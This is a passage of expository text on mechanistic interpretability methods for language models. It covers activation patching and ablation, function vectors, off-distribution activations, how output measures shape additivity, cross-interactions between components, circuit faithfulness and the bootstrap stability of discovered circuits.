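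*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats three earlier objections to mean ablation: it can take the model off distribution in an unprincipled way, change performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model needs. The paper still uses mean ablation. The alternative was to let every component outside the circuit take any value it had during pretraining, and in early results this test was much harder for circuits to pass. Mean ablation is therefore the weaker test, since fixed averages disturb the remaining components less than random values do.

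### Function vectors

One line of research averages clean activations instead of corrupted ones. In in-context learning, a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", where the answer is "dirty". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task itself. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many clean prompts for one task. They then inserted the average into a prompt whose example answers they had shuffled, and measured

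p(right answer, head set to its clean mean) − p(right answer)

Todd and colleagues call this the causal indirect effect. It has the form of a denoising effect, and its second term comes from an ordinary corrupted run. But the inserted value is a fixed average, so the result equals the average pure indirect effect only if the probability is linear in the head's output.

Todd and colleagues averaged the head's activation over prompts with many different final words, which keeps mainly what those prompts share. If the activation came from a single clean prompt that also ended in "clean →", it might already contain "dirty", and patching it would carry over the answer instead of the task. They used the average to test whether the shared part is enough.

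In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects and called the sum a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream at layer 9 had a large effect on accuracy, averaged over six tasks:

| Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |

This last step is no longer mediation analysis, because it adds the vector to the stream and leaves the heads' own outputs in place. The 39.1% also shows that the model still gets some information about the task from shuffled examples, perhaps because the answers indicate what type of word should come next.

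Researchers still find heads this way in newer models. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, applied the procedure to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, using seven relations, such as antonyms, and three prompt formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open and multiple-choice formats.

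They then added antonym vectors to a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty". In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts mostly promoted the beginnings of French words, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Averaging had preserved the prompts' format as well as the antonym relation, because the prompts shared both. The statement of the estimand should therefore specify which prompts were averaged, just as it would specify a corrupted prompt.

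*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses averages to find the heads, then extracts a separate vector from each prompt to study how that prompt's examples form the task.

### Activations that no input produces

Noise, means and zeros can all put a network into states it would not reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies when this happens and when it matters.

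Their simplest case is a layer with two neurons whose normal activations fill a disc of radius r. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Patching the first neuron's value from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. They prove that patching individual neurons always produces normal states only if every value of each neuron can occur with every combination of values of the others. A disc doesn't meet this condition, and neither do most other shapes, so some patches leave the normal region.

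Such a state can change the output by a route the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that separates class A from class B with three ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. The third unit outputs zero on every normal example. They take the average difference between the classes and add it to the two examples of class B. The network now classifies both as class A, but one only because the third unit has switched on. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the patch had reproduced the mechanism for class A.

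They also measured the distance between normal and altered activations for three methods in Llama models: adding an average difference, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features), and swapping learned directions between prompts. For all three, this distance was greater than the baseline distance between sets of normal activations. The methods' conclusions can still be correct, because a shift in activations does not change the output if later layers are insensitive to the direction of the shift.

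Patching a whole component between two real prompts has part of this problem too. The network produced the inserted vector on a real input, which is an advantage over zeros and means, but the later layers still receive a mixture of activations from two prompts, which may never occur naturally. The disc example applies here, with M and its bypass in place of the two neurons. Every mixture is a normal state only if any value of M can occur with any value of the bypass, which is unlikely when both depend on the same earlier layers.

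"Natural" in "natural effect" describes how M gets its value, not whether the patched network is in a normal state. A natural effect by definition combines the input from one run with M's value from another, so a researcher can't remove this mixture entirely and still measure a natural effect. Replacing the whole residual stream at every position after some layer avoids the mixture, but it only reproduces the source run from there on.

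Heimersheim and Nanda expect patching between prompts to take a model less far off distribution than ablation does. This is plausible, but Grant and colleagues did not measure whole-component patching, so their distances do not show how large the difference is. Grant and colleagues propose an extra training objective that pulls altered activations towards normal ones. In a synthetic task, it cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. The objective suits methods that learn which directions to swap, but not ordinary patching, which involves no training. Two of their other suggestions do apply to ordinary patching, namely reporting how far the patched activations lie from normal ones and repeating the intervention in several contexts, because a change with no visible effect in one context can alter the output in another.

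## When effects add up: the output measure and sets of components

A study that patches components one at a time leaves open what they do together. In the gender-bias experiments, Vig and colleagues compared the effect of patching many components at once with the sum of their separate effects. For attention heads on Winobias, the two figures differed by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model, so they concluded that heads work mostly independently. For neurons on the profession sentences, the sum was a small fraction of the joint effect:

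| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | ln(1 + joint effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 xl | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

Vig and colleagues took this as evidence of synergy, meaning that neurons amplify one another's effects. But their output measure is a ratio of probabilities, and a ratio can produce this pattern even if the neurons don't influence one another at all. (The last column is not from their study and is explained below.)

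### The same mechanism on two scales

In the worked example, changing "nurse" to "man" multiplied the ratio p(he)/p(she) by about 93.6, a total effect of 92.6. The natural logarithm of 93.6 is 4.54. Suppose ten components produce this change, and each adds 0.454 to the log-odds of "he" over "she" regardless of the others. Patching one alone multiplies the ratio by 1.57, an effect of 0.57. The ten separate effects sum to 5.7, but patching all ten together has an effect of 92.6.

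On the log-odds scale, the sum of the individual effects and the joint effect are both 4.54, so there is no synergy. The gap on the ratio scale arises because adding log-odds contributions multiplies the corresponding ratios.

The gap widens if more components share the same change. With a thousand equal components, the separate effects sum to 4.55, close to the logarithm. GPT-2 small has almost 10,000 neurons at the profession word, counting the embedding and all 12 layers. The last column of the table gives the sum we would expect from very many small, equal contributions to the log-odds if every sentence had the average joint effect. For GPT-2 small this is 4.7, not far from the reported 4.0.

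Because total effects differ widely between sentences, the average of their logarithms is lower than the logarithm of their average. This could explain the shortfall in GPT-2 small, but it is a less convincing explanation for GPT-2 large. There, a sum of 2.1 would require the edit to multiply the ratio by a geometric mean of no more than about 8 across sentences, although the arithmetic mean is about 98. Some synergy may therefore be real. Neurons in successive layers also carry much of the same information, so adding their separate effects counts it repeatedly, which should raise the sum. Recomputing both figures in log-odds would be a better test. Vig and colleagues repeated several analyses with other measures, including one based on a log ratio, but not this comparison.

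The agreement may also be closer for heads partly because the effects are small. GPT-2 small's total effect on Winobias is only 0.249, and for small changes the ratio and its logarithm change by almost the same amount. If ten components contributed equally to the log-odds and had a joint effect of 0.249, their separate effects would sum to 0.225, about 10% less.

The choice of scale can reverse the sign of a single mediator's interaction with the rest of the network. In the invented example from the gender-bias study, patching the mediator raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28 in the nurse sentence and accounted for a rise from 12.6 to 13.1 in the man sentence. On the ratio scale, the changes are 0.14 and 0.50, so the interaction, which is the second change minus the first, is +0.36. In log-odds, the changes are 0.69 and 0.04, and the interaction is −0.65.

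Comparisons between models also depend on the scale. The total effect on Winobias was almost nine times as large in GPT-2 xl as in the distilled model by the original measure (1.049 versus 0.118), but only about four times as large by the log-based measure (0.446 versus 0.105).

### Four output measures

A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so the two measures contain the same information and rank any set of outputs from a single prompt in the same order. However, effects can add on one measure but not on the other.

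Suppose a model chooses between only two names, and two components each add 2 to the logit difference. The corrupted output is −4, denoising either component gives −2, and denoising both restores the clean output of 0. The four measures in the table describe these same runs:

| Output measure | Effect of one component | Sum of the two | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio (proportional change) | 6.4 | 12.8 | 53.6 |
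| Probability of the right name | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Logit difference | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| KL divergence (reduction) | 0.89 | 1.78 | 1.33 |

KL divergence here measures how far the patched run's probability distribution is from the clean run's. The two components look synergistic when measured by the ratio or the probability. They look redundant when measured by KL divergence, because the first patch already brings the distribution most of the way back. They would also look redundant by probability if the corrupted output were 0 and the clean output 4. Each component would then add 0.38 to the probability by itself, but both together would add only 0.48, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

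Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the more natural unit for a transformer. Apart from the final normalisation, the logit difference is a linear function of the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to it but cannot easily raise a probability by a fixed amount. They point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability.

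The measure also affects which parts of the prompt appear to matter. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared effects at the last token of the subject with effects at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the last token's effects were 4.33 times as large by probability but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With Gaussian noise, the figures were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had larger effects than the middle tokens by probability but smaller effects by logit difference.

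Probability can miss components that hurt performance. On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and denoised one head at a time. In the corrupted run, the average probability of the clean prompt's answer was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027. The Negative Name Mover L11H10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so it went undetected, although the logit difference revealed it.

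With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the right name's starting probability was 0.0005, and measuring probability revealed neither Negative Name Mover. The logit difference can still reveal them because it has no lower limit. Using probability should be less of a problem with noising, which starts from the clean prompt. There the right name has an average probability of about 49%, which can rise when a harmful head is removed.

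The logit difference ignores anything that raises both names' logits equally, which is useful when the question is how the model chooses between them. But it can also improve when a patch merely damages the model. On a corrupted prompt, the model often strongly prefers the wrong answer, so a patch that removes this preference improves the logit difference. In the running example, where the corrupted output is −1.0 and the clean output is 3.0, a patch that removed all preference between the names would raise the output to 0 and appear to recover a quarter of the total effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers' logits or log-probabilities separately.

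KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so a patch cannot score well by damaging the model in a way that happens to favour one name. But it also includes changes unrelated to the task. When a researcher noises a component in the clean run, the divergence can only rise from zero, so helpful and harmful components both get positive scores.

Once the model has run, calculating several measures takes little extra compute. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest doing so, and say that when the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

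### Effects as shares of the total

Researchers often divide a patching effect by the total effect, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the whole effect. Each direction has its own formula:

Share recovered by denoising = [Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted)] / [Y(clean) − Y(corrupted)]

Share lost by noising = [Y(clean) − Y(clean, M(corrupted))] / [Y(clean) − Y(corrupted)]

These are Pearl's two fractions, which are 0.375 and 0.5 in the running example. Putting the noised output into the first formula would instead give the pure direct effect's share, and a value of 1 would mean that the patch did nothing.

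Either share can be negative or greater than 1. A share is negative when denoising a component moves the output further from the clean value, or when noising it improves the output. A share exceeds 1 when the denoised output overshoots the clean output, or when the noised output falls below the corrupted output. Denoising a set of components can overshoot if the set includes those that push the output towards the right answer but leaves out those that push it away.

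A small total effect makes the shares unstable. A gain of 0.2 is 5% of a total effect of 4.0 but 200% of a total effect of 0.1. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) describes this problem in models that judge whether texts have the same author, especially when the scoring function compresses scores into a narrow range. The paper's main results therefore use rank recovery. Among the cases the clean model ranks correctly, this is the fraction in which the patched model still ranks the matching text above the other one. Rank recovery avoids dividing by a small total effect, but it ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a component that narrows the gap without reversing the ranking appears to have no effect.

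Averaging the shares across prompt pairs can make the instability worse. Suppose one pair has a total effect of 4.0 and a gain of 1.0, and another has a total effect of 0.1 and a gain of 0.3. The shares are 25% and 300%, which average to 162.5%. Dividing the average gain by the average total effect gives 32%. This is usually the better summary because a pair with almost no total effect can't dominate it.

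For a related reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, normalises a logit-based measure instead of a probability. Logits vary more smoothly from one patch to another, which makes recovery scores steadier. But a logit-based total effect can also be close to zero.

### Patching two components together

Even in logits, the effects of real components often do not add. Zhang and Nanda restored several adjacent MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together and compared the result with the sum of the layers' separate effects. When they corrupted prompts with noise and measured probability, the highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across their other combinations of corruption and measure, including the logit difference, the highest joint effect was typically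 at least 20% above the highest sum. They suggest that restoring several layers may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them, or that the layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone.

For noising, Theorem 4.1 of Vaidvanathan and colleagues gives an exact account of the difference. Write Y(A) for the output when A is noised in the clean run, and Y(A, B) when both A and B are. For two components,

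Y(clean) − Y(A, B) = [Y(clean) − Y(A)] + [Y(clean) − Y(B)] + cross-interaction

where

cross-interaction = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(clean)

The two terms in square brackets are the total indirect effects of A and B, so the joint effect consists of two pure effects, two individual interactions and one cross-interaction. Only a run with both components noised can reveal the cross-interaction.

The cross-interaction is also the change in A's noising effect when B is already noised. A positive value means each component matters more when the other is missing, as when they do the same job. A negative value means each matters less, as when one depends on the other.

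These signs are the opposite of those for a single component's interaction. If A is the mediator and B is everything in its bypass, the cross-interaction equals the negative of A's interaction. The cross-interaction is therefore +1 for an OR gate and −1 for an AND gate.

Two early MLP layers in GPT-2 small, MLP1 and MLP2 (numbered from zero), have overlapping roles on the Greater-Than task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the average logit of the acceptable year endings minus that of the unacceptable ones. Replacing MLP1's output with its average over corrupted prompts lowered this difference by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the separate effects, 0.891, by a cross-interaction of 0.216. The cross-interaction was similar, at 0.194, when each replacement activation came from an actual corrupted prompt.

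Heads that work in sequence show the opposite pattern. On the IOI task, noising the S-Inhibition head L8H6 lowers the output measure by 1.214, and noising the Induction head L5H5 lowers it by 1.082. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so noising both lowers it by 1.793, less than the 2.296 sum of the separate effects. L8H6 relies partly on what L5H5 passes to it, so adding the separate effects counts some of the same information twice. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a head that helps detect the repeated name.

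For three components, the expansion has three pairwise terms and one term for the triple, which covers whatever the pairs leave unexplained. The general formula holds for any network because it only adds and subtracts patched outputs. But a set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions, which is more than 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. A researcher can keep the calculation manageable by treating a whole group as one component, so that two groups need only four runs.

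### Removing the circuit and removing everything else

Vaidvanathan and colleagues applied this shortcut to GPT-2 small, with the 26 circuit heads as one group and the other 118 as the second. They noised the groups at every token position on 1,000 pairs of prompts, taking activations from prompts with three unrelated names:

| Heads noised | Fall in the logit difference | 95% confidence interval |
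|---|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 | ± 0.14 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 | ± 0.08 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 | ± 0.15 |

Removing every head does less damage on average than removing only the circuit, and the same is true in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The separate effects of the two groups sum to 6.19, and the cross-interaction of −2.52 reduces the total to 3.68 (figures are rounded).

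Noising the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been noised. These heads thus help the model choose the right name with the circuit in place and push it towards the wrong one without it. One possible reason, which the knockouts do not test, is that "John" appears twice in the prompt, so heads that copy names from the text may favour that name once the circuit no longer suppresses it.

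The middle row of the table is also a measure of the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how much of the behaviour survives when a researcher noises everything outside the circuit. Written as a loss,

F = Y(clean) − Y(clean, outside components corrupted)

F is the total indirect effect of the set of components outside the circuit, and a perfectly faithful circuit has F = 0. Wang and colleagues found an average clean logit difference of 3.56, and the IOI circuit's F of 1.44 is about 40% of that. The MLP layers stay unpatched here, so F covers only attention heads.

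F is the effect of a set, so the excluded heads' individual scores cannot establish that a circuit is faithful. Two redundant heads outside the circuit may each have almost no effect when noised alone, while noising both does substantial damage. Excluded heads with large individual effects can also have a small joint effect.

Cancellation can also make an incomplete circuit look faithful. Suppose a model's helpful heads contribute 6 to the logit difference and its harmful heads contribute −2, for a total of 4. A circuit with two thirds of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads also reaches 4, so F is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem. KL divergence avoids some of these cases because it penalises deviations in either direction, but it would still not detect two changes that cancel in the full output distribution.

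### Variation across samples of prompts

All these averages depend on which prompts a researcher uses. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effects vary. They noised each connection, or edge, in GPT-2 small separately on individual prompt pairs, without a gradient approximation. An edge's effect often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the gradient-based method for scoring edges, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

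An average effect can be precise even when the effect varies widely between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error over 1,000 independent pairs is about 1.6% of the mean. The average effects of the IOI heads can therefore have narrow confidence intervals even though most of the heads behave quite differently from prompt to prompt. But if a researcher builds a circuit by keeping only edges whose average effect is above some threshold, a small change in an edge's average can move it in or out of the circuit.

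To measure this second kind of instability, Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement (the bootstrap). They searched for a circuit using each dataset and gradient-based scores, then compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

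| How the prompts varied | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges.

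Bootstrap samples gave less consistent circuits than new datasets, which is surprising because the bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between new datasets. The difference may be partly because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the distinct ones.

The quality of the circuits also limits what the overlap figures can show. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits that Méloux and colleagues list for seven settings have only 3 to 33 edges. With so few edges, adding or dropping one or two changes the Jaccard index considerably. On the IOI task, these circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs, so they were poor accounts of the behaviour. Larger and more faithful circuits might be more stable.

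The settings themselves strongly affected which circuit was found. On the Greater-Than task in the same model, one combination of settings produced a circuit with a Jaccard index of only 0.086 against the median circuit, although both had a circuit error of about 0.2. Méloux and colleagues note that the existence of several equally good circuits could explain such differences, but so could sampling noise and approximation error.

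They recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting the average overlap, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The overlap index gives every edge equal weight, so two circuits could share all their most important edges and still score poorly because they differ in many marginal ones. Weighting edges by their effects might reveal a stable core.
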